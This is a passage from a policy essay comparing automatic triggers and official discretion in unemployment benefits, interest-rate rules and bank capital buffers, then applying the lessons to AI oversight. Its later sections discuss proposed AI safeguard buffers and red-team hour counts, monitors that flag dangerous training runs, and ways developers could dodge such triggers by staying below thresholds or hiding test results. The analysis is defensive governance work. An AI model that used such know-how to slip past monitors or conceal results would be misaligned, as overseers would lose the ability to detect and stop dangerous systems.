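| Part of that due to benefits | 19% | 7% |
| Estimated protection of consumer demand when unemployment rises | 13–30% | 7–20% |

The difference between Europe and the United States comes mostly from benefits. American income taxes absorb slightly more than the European average. Individual countries differ far more than the two totals do. When unemployment rises, the share absorbed ranges from 23 percent in Estonia to 82 percent in Denmark.

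The effect on demand is smaller because extra income changes spending only in households that would otherwise have had to cut back, and those with savings or good credit might not have. Dolls and colleagues tried three ways of identifying the households that would have had to cut back, so their estimates vary widely.

### Whether recessions become milder

To test whether the US economy would fluctuate more without automatic stabilizers, McKay and Reis built a model of it in which many households have little wealth and prices are slow to change. They weakened the stabilizers in the model and measured the change in the variance of output, which is its average squared distance from the mean. Higher variance means bigger booms and recessions.

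| Change in the model | Variance of output | Variance of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cut sales, property and corporate taxes by a tenth | −1% | −1% |
| Replace the progressive income tax with a flat tax | +0.2% | −7% |
| Cut unemployment and poverty benefits by 80% | +6% | −1% |
| All of these, with steadier budget deficits | −2% | +12% |
| The same, when the central bank responds weakly to inflation | +14% | +0.2% |

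Of the three, only benefits noticeably steadied output. They did so mainly by redistributing money. In the model, richer households pay for the benefits and work more to make up for it. Progressive taxes hardly mattered, because most workers face about the same tax rate on an extra dollar in a boom as in a recession. Weakening all the stabilizers made output slightly steadier.

These results seem to conflict with those of Dolls and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Dolls and colleagues calculated how much of each dollar of lost income a household gets back, holding behavior constant. McKay and Reis used a model in which people can change how much they work and save. When the government in the model cuts benefits, for instance, poorer households save more to protect themselves. A country's stabilizers can therefore absorb a large share of lost income and still have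 little effect on the size of its recessions.

The two studies disagree about how much stabilizers help by supporting demand. Dolls and colleagues assume that households unable to borrow cut their spending by the full amount of any loss, so protecting their income also protects the shops they buy from. McKay and Reis find that this effect is negligible in normal times because the central bank already manages demand by changing interest rates. Stabilizers matter more once interest rates are at zero and can't fall further. In a simplified simulation of that case, output fell by about 4 percent with stabilizers and 5 percent without them, while poorer households' consumption fell by nearly 10 percent with them and 15 percent without.

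McKay and Reis may understate the effect of benefits because their model takes the unemployment rate as given. Benefits therefore can't save jobs in the model by supporting spending, though they also can't discourage people from looking for work. In a later paper, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, they found that the need to stabilize the economy raises the best level of unemployment benefits, as a share of former pay, by 13 percentage points. The evidence that stabilizers protect households is strong, but their effect on recessions depends heavily on what the central bank can do.

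A government can also cancel its own stabilizers by passing new tax and benefit laws. Dolls, Fuest and colleagues, in *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization*, added the effect of such laws to that of the existing rules. On this measure, the share of income losses absorbed in the eurozone fell from 48 percent in 2008 to 24 percent in 2011. In some of the countries that the crisis hit hardest, the share was negative in some years, meaning that taxes and benefits made people's losses larger.

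### Waiting for a forecast or a new law

Governments might not need automatic rules if they could predict recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) checked forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defined a recession as a calendar year in which output fell, and counted 153 of them.

| Date of private forecasts | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
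|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

A government that relied on forecasts made in April of the previous year would have missed 97 percent of recessions. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were no better. Forecasters usually saw that something was wrong and lowered their growth forecasts, but by too little, much as AI forecasters were slow to accept that progress had sped up. Economic forecasters also underestimated booms. An and colleagues take this as a hint that forecasters lacked information, though forecasters might also fear looking foolish if they predict a recession that doesn't come.

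American forecasters have a similar record. Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* found only two false alarms, in 1988 and 2022, in a long-running survey, but most of its correct warnings came after the recession had started.

Governments can also wait until a recession is obvious and then pass a new law, but that can take a long time. The last US recession of the 2000s began in December 2007. Congress acted quickly on a small scale, approving about $100 billion in tax rebates in February 2008, and most households had their money by July. The main stimulus act, worth $787 billion, did not become law until February 2009, 14 months after the recession began. The recession was over by June, and the Congressional Budget Office expected less than a quarter of the money to reach the economy by the end of September. The late money was still useful, since unemployment reached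 10 percent that October.

Governments with weak automatic stabilizers do not reliably make up for them with discretionary stimulus. Dolls and colleagues found no sign that countries whose taxes and benefits absorbed less of the shock passed larger stimulus programs in the crisis.

In 2020, however, Congress acted faster than most triggers could have. The president declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13 and signed a $2.2 trillion relief act two weeks later. The act sent most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. A trigger based on monthly unemployment would not have fired until May 8, when the government published April's rate of 14.7 percent. People could see without a forecast or a monthly statistic that restaurants and airlines had lost their customers, and few politicians wanted to argue about whose fault it was.

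Delivering the payments was harder. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) notes that many states' outdated computer systems were overwhelmed by the number of claims, took months to set up the emergency programs and made billions of dollars in improper payments. An automatic trigger would have used the same systems, so it would not have avoided this part of the response lag.

The end of the support also depended on politics. Congress had recognized the emergency quickly but was much worse at judging when it was over. The $600 supplement expired in July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10 percent, because Congress had set an end date instead of a condition for ending it. Congress didn't agree on a smaller replacement until late December. In March 2021, with unemployment down to 6 percent, it approved another $1.9 trillion, which many economists think added to the inflation that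 followed.

### The Sahm rule

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed automatically sending money to households early in a recession. Payments would start when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous year. Averaging keeps one odd month from triggering payments. Because the rule uses the rise in unemployment, it works whether the normal rate is 4 percent or 6 percent.

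In May, June and July 2024, the US government reported unemployment rates of 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 percent, an average of 4.13. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.6 percent. This gap of 0.53 points triggered the rule when the government published the July figure on August 2.

The rule had signaled every US recession since 1970, but no recession followed this time. Employers kept adding jobs, and output grew by nearly 3 percent that year. Unemployment had risen largely because more people, many of them recent immigrants, had started looking for work and had not yet found it.

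Suppose 36 people in a labor force of 1,000 are unemployed, a rate of 3.6 percent. If six more people start looking for work and haven't found any yet, the rate rises to 42 out of 1,006, or 4.2 percent, which triggers the rule even though nobody has lost a job. Sahm warned in 2024 that changes in the labor force were probably distorting the signal.

The US has had only eight recessions since 1970, so a formula can fit all of them and still fail when the labor market changes in a new way. Any trigger for AI could fail in the same way, and it would have even fewer past cases to fit.

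The cost of a false alarm depends on the response. Sahm's original plan was to send out payments worth 0.7 percent of a year's output, or about $200 billion in 2024. Most of that would have gone to people who still had their jobs, in an economy that didn't need it. If the same trigger had only extended unemployment benefits, the money would have gone to unemployed people who had used up their regular benefits, and there would have been relatively few of them with unemployment near 4 percent.

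### Why Congress keeps adding to its own trigger

The United States has had a trigger for longer unemployment benefits since 1970. Under the Extended Benefits program, people who have used up their regular payments can get another 13 weeks, or 20 in some cases. The basic trigger uses the insured unemployment rate, the percentage of the labor force receiving benefits. This rate must average at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and be at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. States can also choose a trigger based on total unemployment, starting at 6.5 percent.

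The insured unemployment rate misses people who never qualified for benefits or have already used them up. In the spring of 2009 it was about 5 percent nationally, while total unemployment was around 9 percent.

The comparison with earlier years causes a different problem, because it also works as a release condition and can end the extra benefits during a long slump. Suppose a state's insured unemployment rate jumps from 4 to 6 percent and stays there. In the first year, the rate is 50 percent above its earlier level, so the extra benefits start. Two years later, it is no higher than in the years it is compared with, so the benefits stop as if the state had recovered, even though jobs are just as hard to find.

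Congress passed separate emergency extensions of unemployment benefits in 1971, 1974, 1982, 1991, 2002, 2008 and 2020. After the 2008 crisis, the regular, emergency and extended programs together offered up to 99 weeks of benefits in the worst-hit states. But Congress had to renew the emergency program repeatedly, and the program lapsed for seven weeks in the summer of 2010 while members argued about the cost.

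These rescues may be one reason the permanent rule stays weak. States normally pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, so a state that adopts a more sensitive trigger pays more. A state that expects Congress to step in anyway has little reason to adopt one. In 2009 Congress temporarily paid the whole cost, and many states then adopted the optional trigger, often only while the federal money lasted. This resembles the flood-plain problem, in which people build houses because they expect the government to protect them.

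Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet proposed a stronger trigger in 2025. Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) sets out the changes:

| | Current program | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Basic trigger | Insured rate of 5% and 20% above the previous two years | State or national unemployment of 5.5%, a national rise of 0.5 points, or an insured rate of 5% |
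| Extra weeks | 13 or 20 | 13, rising to 26, 39 and 52 at unemployment of 6.5%, 7.5% and 8.5% |
| Who pays | Half federal, half state | Federal government |
| Restarting | Not within 13 weeks of the last period | At any time |
| When the rate falls | Payments stop | People already receiving extra weeks can finish them |

The 0.5-point rise is the same trigger as the Sahm rule, so this bill would have mistakenly extended benefits nationwide in August 2024, at a fairly low cost. The steps also make it less important exactly where each threshold is set, because a state that narrowly misses one still gets the weeks of benefits from the step below.

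Critics of longer benefits worry that people will put off looking for work. Anthropic cites research on the 2007–09 recession and the pandemic that found that this effect was small and that the benefits helped families keep up essential spending. The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee in July 2025 and has not become law.

### Support for workers who lose jobs to AI

Wyden proposed a new version of the bill on October 23, 2026, presenting it as preparation for AI. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). A separate program, Transition Wages, would give people who lost their jobs to technological change up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. The bill has little chance of passing while Republicans control the Senate.

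The longer benefits depend only on the unemployment rate, while Transition Wages depend on *why* somebody lost a job. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal that also depends on the cause of job losses. It would tax the tokens that AI systems process and spend the money on jobs in areas such as construction and child care if AI causes mass unemployment.

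It is hard to establish that somebody lost a job because of AI. Suppose a company with 500 customer service workers loses a big client, buys a chatbot and dismisses 100 people. The company may not know how many it would have dismissed without the chatbot. It might also blame AI to impress investors, or avoid mentioning AI to protect its reputation. Paying benefits only to workers displaced by AI would give dismissed workers a reason to blame AI too.

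National statistics don't settle the question either. In testimony to a Senate committee, Palagashvili warned against treating task automation as job loss, because workers whose tasks change may keep their jobs. Two studies discussed in the testimony found weaker hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI, but no broad rise in unemployment in those occupations. Such studies compare groups of workers, so an official couldn't use even a clear result to identify which applicants had lost their jobs to AI.

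The United States has tried before to tie aid to the cause of a job loss. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, groups of workers applied for help and the Labor Department investigated whether foreign trade had cost them their jobs. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues against a version of this "for coders" and for general benefits that work for a financial crisis as well as for AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise calls for better support for people who lose a job "for any reason." This trigger is much simpler because an official only has to confirm that the job is gone.

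A general trigger can still miss harm from AI, especially if it uses only the unemployment rate. If 50 people in a labor force of 1,000 are unemployed and 20 of them stop looking for work, the rate falls from 5 percent to 3.1 percent. Graduates who can't find a first job count as unemployed, but they usually can't claim unemployment insurance. People who keep their jobs at lower pay aren't counted as unemployed.

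Anthropic's proposal uses the unemployment rate as the main trigger but would also have officials watch wages, underemployment and the share of people in work or looking for it. It describes three levels of response, for unemployment of about 5 percent, about 10 percent and above historical peaks. At the second level, Anthropic would support longer benefits and rules that slow how quickly companies replace workers. Since 1948, US unemployment has reached 10 percent only in 1982–83, 2009 and 2020, so a strictly applied 10 percent trigger would leave a great deal of harm without a response. The steps in Wyden and Bennet's 2025 bill start much earlier.

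Lasting job losses would also need a different release condition. As Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out, unemployment insurance was designed to replace income temporarily, not to carry workers through a permanent change in the economy. Extra weeks of benefits help someone whose industry will recover, but an experienced translator whose occupation is disappearing may need a new career, even if national unemployment is 4 percent.

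Wage insurance is one way to help a displaced translator without deciding whether AI is to blame. When someone loses a job and takes a new one at lower pay, the government would cover part of the difference for a limited time. Anthropic reports that American evidence on such schemes is encouraging, with more people returning to work, but that studies in Canada and Germany were less favorable. Officials could run a scheme using only a worker's old and new pay, and it would work the same way whether few or many workers were displaced.

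## Interest-rate rules and bank capital buffers

Central banks and bank supervisors also use formulas, but they mostly treat them as advice and make the final decision themselves. Economists have used the same models of the economy to compare formulas that react to current data with those that react to forecasts. Central banking is therefore the closest available test of whether officials should act on observations or predictions.

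### The Taylor rule

In 1993 the American economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the short-term interest rate that a central bank sets:

i = r + p + 0.5(p − p*) + 0.5y

Here i is the recommended rate, r is the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) that keeps the economy in balance, p is inflation over the past year, and p* is the central bank's inflation target. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. Taylor set both r and p* at 2 percent.

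When inflation is on target and output is at its sustainable level, the rule gives a recommended rate of 4 percent. If inflation rises to 4 percent and output is 1 percent above its sustainable level, the recommended rate becomes 2 + 4 + 0.5(4 − 2) + 0.5(1) = 7.5 percent. The two extra points of inflation add three points to the rate, so borrowing costs more even after adjusting for inflation, and people spend less.

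Taylor offered the formula only as an example of a reasonable rule. According to *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (Orphanides, 1997), it attracted attention because it closely matched the rates that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had set since 1987.

### How far ahead to look

The Taylor rule sets interest rates based on current inflation and output, but a change in rates can take two or three years to have its largest effect, so many economists have wanted central banks to react to forecasts instead. If the price of imported oil jumps, for example, a central bank that uses forecasts can act before other prices start to rise.

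Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, tested this idea in five models of the US economy that differed in how long inflation persists and how quickly interest rates affect it. For each model, they looked for the rule that kept inflation and output steadiest without large swings in interest rates. The rules could use forecasts up to five years ahead.

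The best rules never used forecasts more than a year ahead, and the forecasts helped very little. Compared with the best rule that used only current data, they reduced the combined variability of inflation and output by at most 5 percent in three models and 10 percent in a fourth. In the fifth model, forecasts helped only if the central bank cared solely about inflation, and the improvement was about 20 percent.

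Rules that looked further ahead could make the economy unstable. If a central bank promises to react strongly to inflation two or more years away, people may expect inflation to return to target whatever happens today. Nothing then determines today's inflation, which can jump simply because people expect it to. Levin and colleagues checked ten rules from earlier research. Only two avoided this problem in all five models, and both looked ahead a year or less. The five that looked ahead two years or more each had the problem in at least two models.

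A rule could also fail because its designer had relied on the wrong model. One rule worked well in the model with the most persistent inflation, but in the simplest model its losses were more than nine times those of the best current-data rule. Levin and colleagues then looked for a rule that worked reasonably well everywhere, much as RAND looks for plans that hold up under many assumptions. They arrived at

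new rate = last quarter's rate + 0.4 × (inflation forecast one year ahead − target) + 0.4 × output gap

If the rate was 4 percent last quarter, the inflation forecast is one point above target and the output gap is 1 percent, the rule sets the new rate at 4.8 percent. In each of the five models, this rule was at most 20 percent worse than that model's best current-data rule for a central bank that gave output the same weight as inflation, or a third as much. It did badly for a bank that cared only about inflation. Levin and colleagues note that a single rule using only current data can also do well in all five models.

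These results favor reacting to observations, or to forecasts no more than a year ahead. The results depend on inflation and output changing gradually, so that this quarter's figures are a good guide to next year's. Current data would be much less useful for overseeing an AI ability that appears suddenly.

### When the data are wrong

Levin and colleagues assumed that a central bank knows current inflation and output exactly. But statisticians revise those figures for years, and nobody can directly observe how much output an economy can sustain.

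Orphanides put the estimates that Federal Reserve staff had made at the time, from 1987 to 1992, into the Taylor rule, then repeated the calculation with the figures as they stood in late 1994. The largest gap between the two recommended rates in any quarter was almost two percentage points. The standard deviation of the gap was 0.58 points, slightly more than that of the quarterly changes in the Fed's actual rate.

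Errors in estimating the output gap caused most of the average difference. The staff's estimates at the time put output 1.25 percent below its sustainable level on average, but the 1994 figures put it only 0.23 percent below. Because the rule multiplies the gap by 0.5, this error alone lowered the recommended rate by about half a point.

Waiting for better data would not have solved the problem. Even a year after each quarter, the recommendation for that quarter had changed by as much as 1.7 points. Revisions can also make officials look as if they broke a rule when they followed it. In 1992, the Fed's rate was above the Taylor rule on the figures available at the time. Revised figures made it seem that the Fed had kept its rate below the rule, which some observers explained as help for a strained financial system.

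A bad estimate can do great harm even if officials follow the rule faithfully. *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2002) applied the rule to the 1970s using data available at the time. The rule would have recommended rates similar to those the Fed chose, which failed to prevent a decade of high inflation.

Forecasters start from the same faulty data, so this is not a reason to rely on forecasts instead. But it does weaken the contrast between observing and predicting, because a figure for "current" output is partly an estimate. Orphanides also found that the Fed's decisions fit its staff's forecasts for three or four quarters ahead better than they fit current data. The Fed was therefore already looking about as far ahead as Levin and colleagues later recommended.

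The Swedish economist Lars Svensson wanted central banks to rely on forecasts openly. Levin and colleagues report that he recommended that the Fed and the European Central Bank adjust their policy until forecast inflation returns to target. A bank that does this commits to an inflation target but not to a formula for setting interest rates. Its forecast can include officials' judgment about events that no model covers, such as a war or a banking scandal.

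The five-model test can't refute this argument because its forecasts came from equations, without human judgment. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out this possible benefit. However, outsiders can't easily check a forecast that depends on judgment, and a central bank could adjust its forecast to justify a decision it already wanted to make. With a published formula, the public can at least compare the decision with the formula's result.

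### A buffer for bank lending

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the world's main financial centers, has made this kind of comparison part of an international standard called the countercyclical capital buffer. A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses. Under the standard, supervisors make banks hold more capital when lending across the economy grows unusually fast, and lower the requirement when trouble comes. The main purpose is to let banks keep lending during a crisis. Higher capital requirements may also slow a lending boom, but the committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) treats this as a side benefit.

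The signal is the credit-to-GDP gap. Officials divide total lending to households and businesses by the country's yearly output (GDP), and subtract the ratio's long-term trend. The guide recommends no buffer for a gap of 2 percentage points or less and the full 2.5 percent for a gap of 10 or more. In between, it recommends

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

If lending is 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 6 percentage points and the buffer is 1.25 percent. The buffer percentage applies to a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones. A bank with $100 billion in risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion of capital.

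Officials must calculate and publish this recommendation, but they don't have to follow it. They must also publicly explain what information they used to make their decision. This approach is called guided discretion. Officials give banks up to 12 months' notice before raising the buffer, but cuts take effect immediately.

The Basel Committee had good reasons for not making the formula automatic. Suppose lending is 150 percent of GDP, on trend, and then a recession cuts GDP by 4 percent while lending stays the same. The ratio rises to about 156 percent, and the formula gives a buffer of about 1.3 percent. An automatic rule would then require banks to hold more capital just when businesses most needed loans.

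According to *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, the indicator has been a robust single sign of growing financial weakness across many countries and crises, although critics have raised fair points about measurement and how well it works in emerging economies. It is less useful for recognizing that a crisis has started, because lending often keeps growing for a while after it begins. The committee therefore advises officials to look at market prices and banks' losses as well when deciding whether to release the buffer.

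### March 2020

When COVID-19 closed much of the economy, several authorities cut their buffers between March 11 and March 16, 2020:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1%, due to rise to 2% in December | 0% |
| Sweden | 2.5% | 0% |
| Norway | 2.5% | 1% |
| Hong Kong | 2% | 1% |
| United States | 0% | Nothing to release |

These officials acted well before any GDP figures reflected the damage. Those figures then raised the credit-to-GDP ratio, so a formula that released the buffer only when the gap narrowed would have kept it in place.

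British officials had also done better than the guide before the crisis. Lending in Britain had been well below its trend since the 2008 crash, so the guide recommended a buffer of zero. The Bank of England had decided to require 1 percent in normal conditions anyway, so it had a buffer to release. It estimated that the cut would support up to £190 billion of lending to businesses. Nobody can be sure how much of that lending depended on the cut, because the government was also guaranteeing loans and the Bank was lending to banks cheaply.

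Discretion worked less well in countries that had built up no buffer. Raising a buffer costs banks money immediately, while the benefit comes in a crisis that may be years away, so officials are tempted to wait. But following the guide more strictly wouldn't have helped in the United States, where the gap was also below zero.

In 2022 the Basel Committee said it saw benefits in requiring a buffer in normal times, as Britain does. Officials then only have to recognize a crisis once it has started, which is usually much easier than spotting a boom in advance.

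### Mehta's buffers for AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI. It would cover models that companies use internally, such as for research, because these are often more capable than the models on sale and few laws apply to them. An AI company's buffer would consist of safeguards, such as more testing, outside audits and limits on what a model can access. Three measures would determine how strong the safeguards must be.

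The first, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), is a rough estimate of how much harm a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the compute used to train the model. A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it can affect. A and R range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used system in the industry.

Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave:

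CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

Each group's hours count for less if the testers work for the developer or can see little of the model's inner workings. The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS), which also runs from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model behaves safely when testers attack it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks. Mehta lists the score's inputs but gives no formula for combining them.

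Mehta's appendix works through an imaginary research agent that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Its autonomy is about 0.70 but could be as high as 0.85, because the company has only partly disclosed which tools the agent can use. Its reach is about 0.15 but could be 0.25. The best estimate of ECAR is therefore 3.15 × 10²⁵. To penalize secrecy, Mehta uses the top of each range instead and gets 6.4 × 10²⁵. This puts the agent in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10²⁵.

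The testing record looks long until the weights are applied:

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A national AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A model in the strictest tier needs 1,000 counted hours and a robustness score of 0.75. This one has 588 hours and a score of 0.62, so the company would have to restrict the agent's network access and stop it from writing to the software that feeds other products. The company also couldn't give the agent more users or tools until independent testers had examined it.

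The weights give the company a reason to let outsiders see more. To make up the missing 412 hours through the national institute, it would need 1,030 hours of testing at the institute's current level of access, but only 412 with full access. The penalty for secrecy works less well in this example. If the company disclosed every tool and fixed autonomy at 0.70, the uncertainty about reach alone would still put ECAR at 5.25 × 10²⁵, in the strictest tier, so the company would benefit only if it resolved the uncertainty about both autonomy and reach.

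### An index of capability surges

Mehta proposes a Capability Surge Index for adjusting the buffers across the whole industry. It would track how fast total ECAR is growing at the most important AI companies, progress on tests of AI agents, and any crossings of dangerous-capability thresholds. As with the credit gap, officials would have to respond to the index publicly but could decide how far to tighten the rules. A model that crossed a threshold declared in advance could face tighter controls immediately, without a decision by officials.

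The main part of the index could miss the kind of surge it is meant to detect. Because autonomy is measured against the industry's most autonomous system, a model's score doesn't change if every company's models become twice as autonomous together. Total ECAR would then grow only if compute or reach did. The agent tests might still reveal the surge, so officials would need to give them substantial weight.

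The comparison with banks also fails in a crisis. Supervisors then release capital buffers so that banks can use the money, whereas an AI company would need its safeguards most. Mehta would relax them when progress slows, partly because rules that sometimes loosen are more likely to survive a change of government, but slower progress doesn't make existing models safer.

Mehta acknowledges other limits. Nobody keeps accounts of an AI model's capabilities that auditors could check as they check a bank's. Investors don't continuously reprice an AI company's risk of causing a disaster. If bank buffers fail, a central bank can lend as a last resort, but no institution can do anything similar once a dangerous model has spread. The 12 months' notice that banks get would be far too long for AI, which changes within weeks or months.

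Companies could also manipulate the measures. Banks used favorable assumptions to make their assets look safer, so supervisors set a floor on a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets, at 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. Mehta suggests standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, which would work similarly.

The proposal is untested and every threshold in the example is illustrative, though the paper outlines exercises in which companies and officials would rehearse an emergency. The US agencies that would run the system have no power to demand reports. Mehta recognizes that precise-looking ratios could give false assurance. For now, the testing hours are probably the most useful part, because companies could start publishing them without agreeing on how dangerous any model is.

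### Crises too fast for officials

British officials could use their judgment in March 2020 because they had days to decide, but they may not have that long in a future crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann, economists at the London School of Economics and the Bank of Canada, argue in their 2024 column *How the Financial Authorities Can Respond to AI Threats to Financial Stability* that AI could make financial crises too fast for central banks' usual case-by-case decisions.

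When a shock hits, each bank must decide whether to hold or sell its risky assets. The first to sell gets the best price, and the last may go bankrupt. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, explain that AI systems can make this choice very quickly and may all choose the same way, because many banks buy similar systems from the same few suppliers. The systems absorb the shock if they hold, but if they sell, a crisis that once took days or weeks could be over in minutes or hours. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), which Danielsson codirects, points out that most emergency lending still depends on human decisions and even committee meetings.

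The two economists want central banks to promise to lend cash automatically when market indicators reach a set level. The promise alone might prevent a crisis. Suppose a central bank will lend freely against government bonds once their price has fallen 5 percent. An AI system then has little to gain from joining a wave of selling that pays off only if the price falls 10 percent. If every system predicts that the others will keep their bonds, the central bank may never have to lend.

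This trigger is also less likely than a stock market circuit breaker to produce a magnet effect, because a promise of cash makes it safer to wait. But banks may take bigger risks because they know help is coming. Danielsson and Uthemann would limit this by requiring banks to pledge assets worth more than the loan.

Their case rests on a game-theoretic model described in Danielsson (2024), and no crisis driven by modern AI has tested it. They also expect crises to start in areas nobody is monitoring, so a trigger designed around the last crisis could miss the next one. Partly for this reason, they suggest that central banks may need their own AI systems to choose a response during a crisis. That would replace an official's discretion with a machine's, which would be fast enough but harder for the public to predict or check.

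They are more doubtful about a "kill switch" for an AI system that takes excessive risks. If a large part of the market relies on that system, nobody can be sure how the rest of the market will function once the system is turned off.

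## How to write a trigger that works

Stock exchanges and central banks have had decades to adjust their rules. A legislature writing a trigger for AI has few past cases to learn from, so it has to reason from likely consequences and error rates. It must decide when the trigger fires, how to keep companies from dodging it, and how the response ends.

### Setting the level

A trigger should stop an activity when the expected harm averted is greater than the expected cost of a needless stop. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that a stop averts and C the cost of a needless stop, stopping pays when

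p × H > (1 − p) × C

It's easy to overestimate p, the chance that an alarm is real, because it depends on how rare the danger is as well as how good the test is. Suppose 1 training run in 1,000 is dangerous, and a test catches 95 percent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe runs. Only about 9 percent of the 1,094 alarms are real, so stopping at an alarm is worthwhile only if stopping a dangerous run prevents more than about 10 times the harm that stopping a safe run causes.

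These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows what fraction of training runs are dangerous. If 1 in 100 runs were dangerous, about half the alarms would be real, and a stop would be justified whenever the harm was slightly greater than the cost. If only 1 in 10,000 were dangerous, the harm would have to be about 105 times the cost. This is a good argument for using compute as a first filter. A larger share of the remaining models are dangerous, so the same test produces fewer false alarms for each real one.

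A second test changes the result a great deal. The table assumes that the second test is as accurate as the first and that the two make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Dangerous runs stopped, out of 100 | Safe runs stopped, out of 99,900 | Alarms that are real | Stopping pays if harm exceeds cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop if the single test flags the run | 95 | 999 | 9% | 10.5 |
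| Stop only if both tests flag it | 90 | 10 | 90% | 0.11 |
| Stop if either test flags it | Nearly 100 | 1,988 | 5% | 20 |

In practice, the same feature of a safe run may cause false alarms in both tests. For example, a model that is supposed to be practicing hacking could set off any monitor for hacking. If the second test ruled out only half of the false alarms, about 15 percent of the remaining alarms would be real, instead of 90 percent.

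A graded response also makes false alarms cheaper. Suppose a one-hour hold costs $50,000 and a long stop costs $5 million. Ordering a long stop after every alarm from the single test would waste about $5 billion over the 100,000 runs. Holding each flagged run for an hour, and extending the stop only if an independent second test also flagged the run, would waste about $100 million. The graded rule would let through about five more dangerous runs, so it is better unless each of those does more than about $1 billion of harm.

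Kolt and colleagues suggest that policymakers may sometimes need to act on weaker evidence, tightening safety standards when testers' interim results point to a dangerous ability instead of waiting for the final results. They argue that the harm from delay can multiply as a failure spreads between connected systems, while the burden of early safeguards usually just adds up. But interim results will be wrong more often. If an interim test caught 80 percent of dangerous runs and wrongly flagged 5 percent of safe ones, fewer than 2 percent of its alarms would be real, and a response would be worthwhile only if it averted harm more than 62 times as great as the burden it imposed. Such an alarm could easily justify extra guardrails, which is their example, but rarely a long stop.

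### Dodging the trigger

Developers may change their behavior once they know about a trigger. They might stay just below its threshold, hurry to finish before it applies, or stop looking for the signal that sets it off.

Developers are most tempted to stay below a trigger when a small difference in the signal makes a large difference in cost. Suppose a duty costs $5 million and begins at 10²⁶ operations. A developer planning a run 4 percent above that level can save $5 million by trimming the run slightly. If the cost of the duty rose in proportion to compute instead, the same cut would save only about $200,000.

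A regulator could also move the threshold often or keep it secret. That makes it harder for companies to stay just below it, but they can't plan for a threshold they don't know, and cooperation may suffer too. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a disaster. When they didn't know the threshold for disaster, they contributed far less, even though everyone would have preferred to cooperate. Publishing the threshold and varying the test is probably better, for instance by changing the questions and examining a random sample of models just below the threshold.

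Investors who fear a trading halt may sell before it comes, and AI developers may release products before a rule takes effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives them a reason to rush. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk AI system on the market before the new rules apply, it can keep selling more units of that system afterward without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by ending the exemption after a year or two.

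A trigger based on test results gives companies a reason to stop testing. To prevent this, a rule can require tests on a schedule and treat a missing result as a failed one. It also needs penalties for hiding results. Suppose a stop would cost a company $5 million and the regulator discovers one in five hidden results. The fine must then exceed $25 million to make hiding unprofitable. If outside auditors receive their own copy of the records and discover half of the hidden results, a fine of just over $10 million is enough.

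Using several signals helps only if the rule combines them well. If a stop requires every signal to agree, a developer can avoid it by suppressing just one. If any one signal can trigger a stop, avoiding it is harder but false alarms are more common. A sensible compromise is to let any signal start a short hold and require more evidence for a long stop.

### Ending a stop

Pausing a run should be easier than restarting it. Any staff member on duty can reasonably be allowed to pause a run, but the decision to restart should belong to someone whose deadlines don't depend on it. That person should also have to write down their reasons so others can check them later.

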